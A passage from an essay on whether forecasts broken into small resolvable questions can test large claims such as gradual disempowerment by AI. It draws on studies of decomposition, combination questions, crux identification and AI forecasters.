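3. Two worlds could therefore give the same answer to every small question even though the claim is true in only one of them.
4. Question writers prefer questions that are easy to settle.

If all four are true, someone could score well on the parts and still know little about the whole.

Breaking a question into parts loses much more for some gradual claims than for others. Gradual disempowerment is a claim about relationships between systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in one system to spread to the others, and a list of separate declines would leave that out. A forecast about capability diffusion, such as that half of firms will use AI by 2030, is mostly about a level, so splitting it by industry or firm size loses very little.

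### Two societies with the same indicators

In a thought experiment, two societies in 2040 match on every question but still differ on the claim. In both, workers receive 50% of national income, 65% of adults vote, AI assists with 40% of work hours, officials catch 75% of the errors that auditors plant, and people sign off on 90% of large public contracts.

In the first society, every ministry still employs people who can do its work without AI, and its contracts let it change suppliers. If voters elected a government that wanted to cut back on AI, it could do so. In the second, those employees retired long ago, and the firms that run tax collection also pay for both main parties' campaigns. A new government could pass a law to cut back on AI, but within weeks it would be unable to collect taxes or pay pensions and would have to repeal the law.

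A forecaster who predicted all five indicators exactly would get a perfect score in either society. But people in the second have lost much more of their influence, because they can no longer reverse their reliance on AI.

This shows that a particular list of questions can miss the difference, not that every list would. The two societies differ in their staffing, contracts and party funding, and a question writer could ask about each. If two societies matched on every observable fact, including what happened when people tried to change course, it would be hard to say what the disagreement about them was.

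People may never try to change course, and data on how much they use AI doesn't show whether they could. Moon and Boudreaux suggest testing whether organisations can restore human decision-making, which would help because a test can resolve a forecast. For example, forecasters could predict whether a ministry that switches off its AI for a week in 2035 will process at least 80% of its usual claims.

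Even these tests can miss connections. Suppose each of ten ministries needs 100 emergency staff to cope without AI, and they share a pool of 300. Each ministry would pass if tested alone, but at most three could cope at once. Testing four together would expose the problem.

Asking directly about reversibility seriously weakens the objection, because it measures what the other questions left out. It can't remove the objection completely, because no government would switch off all its AI at once just to resolve a forecast, and the societies might differ in some way nobody has thought to ask about.

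### Asking from several angles

Suppose someone had predicted in 1970 that more future progress would come from computers than from rockets. They would have been right, but it is hard to write a single question that captures the prediction. A question about the farthest distance travelled by a rocket-launched craft would be a poor choice, because an old probe coasting through space would keep setting records.

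The forecaster could instead have compared computing and rocketry on several measures: their shares of GDP, how many people had owned a computer or flown in a rocket, and how far the cost of a calculation or of lifting a kilogram into orbit had fallen. Each measure has flaws, but computing would have led by so much that a dispute about one of them would hardly matter.

The AI-written indicator questions in Dai and colleagues' study show why relying on one wording is risky. Among very similar pairs of questions with numerical thresholds, 84% used different thresholds and 24% resolved differently. Suppose that each pair had one intended answer and that each question independently missed it at the same rate. That rate would be about 14%, since 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.24. A majority of five such questions would then miss the intended answer only about 2% of the time. (The true rate is probably below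 14%, because some pairs with different thresholds were really asking different things.)

This calculation works only if the questions' flaws are unrelated. The five indicators in the thought experiment all measured what was happening but not what people could undo, so fifty more of the same kind would not have helped. Asking from several angles is therefore a good answer to problems of wording, but it doesn't answer the objection if all the questions omit the same thing.

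### Forecasting the parts together

Small questions do not have to be scored separately. They can be joined into *combination questions*, which ask about several events at once. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) gives the example of asking whether it will rain tomorrow in both of two cities, or in the first but not the second.

Suppose Dana and Frank forecast whether workers' share of income will fall below 50% by 2040 and whether new laws that year will follow public opinion less closely than today. Both give each event a 50% chance, so they will get identical scores on the separate questions. But Dana thinks the declines reinforce each other, so she gives 45% to both happening, 45% to neither and 5% to each happening alone. Frank thinks they are unrelated and gives 25% to each of the four combinations.

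If both declines happen, Dana's logarithmic score on the combination is ln 0.45 ≈ −0.80 and Frank's is ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. If only one happens, Dana gets −3.00 and Frank still gets −1.39. If Dana's probabilities are right, she should beat Frank by 0.37 on average. Scoring the combination takes into account how separate events are related, as the energy score does for separate dates.

One country provides only one result, though, so organisers would need forecasts for many countries or regions. The number of possible combinations of answers also grows quickly, from four for two yes-or-no questions to 1,024 for ten. A practical compromise would be to ask about pairs of questions, since ten questions form only 45 pairs.

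It isn't clear how well people judge the connections between events. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, found that language models of the time were significantly worse at combination questions than at other kinds. Its human participants forecast only the individual events, so it didn't test their judgment of connections. The researchers multiplied those forecasts as if the events were unrelated, and superforecasters still had a better Brier score than the best model, at 0.076 compared with 0.130. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

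Two declines can also occur together without reinforcing each other, for example because a recession caused both. A better question would use the order of events. Forecasters could predict whether voters' influence will fall more after 2032 in regions where AI replaced more workers before then than in similar regions where it replaced fewer. Joint forecasts address the complaint that small questions resolve separately, but only questions about timing or comparisons come close to testing whether the declines reinforce each other.

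### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

Another option is to ask the large question alongside the small ones, even if nobody can resolve it. CSET tried this in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, for which Page (2021) asked 17 people from government, industry and research how the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley would change over five years. Ten expected it to improve, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. The survey deliberately defined the relationship loosely, as the flow of resources such as information, technology and talent.

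Page chose the small questions after interviewing participants. He asked them what a better or worse relationship would look like, and had them imagine that it had turned out better or worse than they expected and explain why. Their answers led to two measures of the relationship, contracts and the department's access to technical talent. They also led to six factors that might affect it: Chinese military aggression, China's technological abilities, the strength of the US technology sector, political polarisation, distrust of the military and government, and protests by technology workers. Page then chose 19 metrics for the measures and factors, and the participants and 382 members of Foretell forecast them.

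The optimists' forecasts differed significantly from the others' on three metrics:

| Metric | Expected improvement | Expected no change or decline | Foretell's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of five big technology companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Those companies' annual defence contracts, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

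Foretell's members sided with the less optimistic group on all three. Page suggests that participants use this information to adjust their expectations, which should reduce disagreement. But he didn't survey them again, so the study showed where participants disagreed, but not that the forecasts reduced their disagreement.

With only 17 participants and 19 metrics, some of the differences could be chance. The defence contracts metric correlated most strongly with people's overall expectations, at 0.7. Squaring this suggests that the metric accounts for about half of the variation in them, but with so few people the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Contracts are also one of the study's two measures of the relationship. A person who expects the relationship to improve will naturally expect more contracts, so the metric is partly another measure of the disagreement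 rather than an explanation for it.

Participants in the study mostly agreed on how the factors would affect the relationship. For example, 82% thought that more Chinese aggression would improve it, and 76% thought that more protests would harm it. But they disagreed about a stronger technology sector, which 24% thought would improve the relationship and 29% thought would worsen it. No forecast of a metric such as revenue could settle this disagreement, because the two groups would draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast.

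Several participants raised issues that were hard to measure, including AI regulation, the department's culture and the obstacles facing companies new to defence work. Page recommends scenarios for these. The survey also asked about each factor's effect separately, so it couldn't show whether one factor changes the effect of another. For instance, a Chinese attack might make engineers less willing to protest.

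Asking people the large question as well as the small ones shows how much of their disagreement the small questions explain, which makes it harder to overlook whatever those questions leave out. The large question still can't be scored, so this doesn't weaken the objection.

After a question is split into parts, someone still has to combine the forecasts, a step the RAND Forecasting Initiative calls "recomposition". Analysts consult managers and subject experts about how the forecasts interact, then produce a dashboard, report or index. This step accounts for the connections between the parts, but through a judgment that nobody scores. Analysts could make that judgment easier to check by writing down beforehand what they would conclude from each pattern of results.

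### Does splitting a question improve accuracy?

Even if the parts omit something, splitting a question might still produce better estimates of the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several components, which the researchers combined by multiplication. These are some of the average errors, expressed as the ratio between the estimate and the truth, so 1 is perfect:

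| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Annual immigrants from Argentina to the US | 4.9 | 47 |
| US bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting a question into parts reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but increased it for three of the four smaller ones. It helps when people find the total hard to imagine but know something about its components. People disagreed as much about each component of Argentine immigration as about the total, so splitting that question only added sources of error.

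Errors can also compound. If two components are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. Such errors are likely in AI forecasts, since someone who overestimates AI's abilities will probably be too high on every component that depends on them.

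MacGregor and Armstrong's participants estimated facts that someone could look up, so the results may not carry over to forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* points out that hardly anyone has tested whether multiplying the probabilities of several yes-or-no events produces better forecasts than estimating the final probability directly. It quotes a 2006 review that found gains from splitting a time series into its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation, but warned that splitting can backfire if the parts are unfamiliar or the extra judgments tire people. The post proposes a small trial in which four forecasters could make 70 forecasts in under six hours.

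In a more recent experiment with AI forecasters, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 forecasting questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. Gemini's average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions did better 94.4% of the time.

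The improvement may not have come from splitting the question. The sub-questions came with extra research, most of it done two days after the original research, and the experiment had no comparison in which GPT-5 spent the same extra effort on the original question. Sub-questions also apparently made Gemini's probabilities more realistic without making it better at picking out which events would happen. The part of the penalty due to unrealistic probabilities fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the measure of how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't happen also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083.

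All 500 original questions could resolve, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting would improve judgments about a claim that never does.

### Multiplying many steps

If an outcome requires several steps, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The formula is correct, but people may apply it badly. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. The same numbers implied a 25% chance that he would win the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

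In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to give too low a result, for three reasons. People underestimate how much they would revise their views if the earlier stages had happened. They forget other possible routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so each added stage lowers the estimate, and a motivated sceptic can keep adding stages.

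Suppose someone lists five steps towards disempowerment and gives each a 60% chance. Multiplying them gives 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But in a world where firms had already replaced most workers and governments had stopped depending on income tax, the later steps might look much more likely. If the five probabilities were 60%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the product would be about 33%.

Trump's nomination is weak evidence of a general bias, because unlikely things sometimes happen and Yudkowsky picked the example after the surprise. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability depend on the previous steps, and had left out other routes because he thought one was much more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another reader thought it would still be very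 hard to adjust about 30 probabilities correctly for everything assumed to have happened before.

Splitting a question into alternative routes can bias the total upwards. If five routes to disempowerment each have a 20% chance, adding the probabilities gives 100%. If the routes are independent, the true figure is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%, and if they nearly always occur together, it is little more than 20%. A forecaster can check for bias by also estimating the total directly. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that at least one is wrong, but doesn't show which to trust.

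### Questions nobody asked

Question writers tend to choose questions that are easy to settle, but they can change this habit. The pressure to choose such questions can be strong. Bosse and colleagues' system, for example, drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after removing duplicates and any question without top marks for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. The designers considered relevance to decisions secondary and didn't focus on it. They also wanted the answers to be as unrelated as possible, because independent questions provide more evidence of skill. That makes sense for testing AI forecasters, but testing a claim about mutual reinforcement requires questions with related answers.

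*Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, finds the trade-off between rigor and relevance in the US intelligence tournaments too. It recommends involving officials in writing the questions and giving them a simple way to request forecasts.

Some critics doubt that better questions would be enough. A former adviser at the UK Treasury argues that forecasters spend weeks on definitions while senior officials often don't know which risks they should consider. Such officials need help finding the question, and a slightly more accurate probability makes little difference to them. Another critic, a successful forecaster, says philanthropists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without visibly improving decisions.

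Defenders reply that forecasts have already influenced important decisions, although they can't disclose many of the details. They add that beliefs about how fast AI will progress already affect careers, donations and policy, so making them more accurate is worthwhile. They also argue that recording what economists and AI researchers expect now will show governments whose advice to trust later. Outsiders can't evaluate confidential examples, and a forecast can influence a decision without improving it. The argument about building a record is more convincing, but it works only if enough of the questions resolve.

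The former Treasury adviser does see a use for probabilities. Two people in the same meeting can both say "likely" when their estimates differ by 40 percentage points, and stating the numbers exposes the disagreement. For this purpose, that matters more than winning a tournament. Page's study used probabilities in much this way.

Decision-makers can also ask about their own future judgments. One AI safety researcher complained that prediction markets kept focusing on when AI would reach various abilities, and said it would be more useful to know which lines of research would look worthwhile in hindsight. Another person then opened markets on whether, in four years, they would consider particular research programmes important. Such questions are much closer to what a researcher wants to know, but forecasters have to predict one person's opinion.

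The right people may still choose the wrong questions. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had AI models repeatedly forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events on Metaculus. They looked for *cruxes*, sub-questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to name the cruxes in advance. The two lists overlapped less than when the researchers randomly shuffled which crux belonged to which list.

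Before one game, for example, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. The instructions may explain part of the mismatch, since the example compares a prediction about the coming game with a fact about a past one. Nobody has shown that people are equally bad at naming their cruxes. But the result is a reason to look for sub-questions in forecasters' written reasoning after they have tried to answer the large question, as well as asking forecasters for sub-questions in advance.

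### Numbers and reasons

Some forecasters think their reasoning is more valuable than their probabilities. A good forecaster might work out how often bills fail at each stage in Congress, and other people could reuse that model for years. Tournaments discourage such work because they often have 30 to 50 questions, and a quick, roughly right answer to each is usually the best strategy. In one project on AI risk, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each.

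Splitting a forecast of gradual disempowerment into separate probabilities may lose the reasoning that connects them. A forecaster might write that as governments depend less on taxing wages, they will pay less attention to voters. One probability for the fall in revenue from wage taxes and another for the change in government behaviour would not convey this connection.

Knowing the reasons behind forecasts also helps when combining them. Suppose three analysts each start at 50% and arrive at a 70% chance that a wanted man is in a particular house. If they all relied on the same photograph, the combined estimate should stay near 70%. If each had independent evidence, the combined odds would be (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, a probability of about 93%.

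Defenders of plain numbers point out that most of us use weather forecasts without reading the meteorologist's reasoning. A sudden change in opinion is also easier to see in a number than in thousands of written comments. A well-written explanation can be persuasive and wrong, so readers still need the forecaster's record to know how much to trust it.

Forecasters could combine the two by attaching a prediction to each important link in their reasoning. For the link between taxes and voters, they could predict whether laws will follow public opinion less closely in countries where taxes on wages have shrunk than in similar countries where they haven't. That would test one reason for expecting disempowerment, even if the overall claim never resolves.

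Organisers would need explanations from many forecasters. Extracting cruxes from a single forecast worked better for Reber and colleagues than asking for them in advance, but it still missed many of the points on which the same model's other forecasts disagreed.
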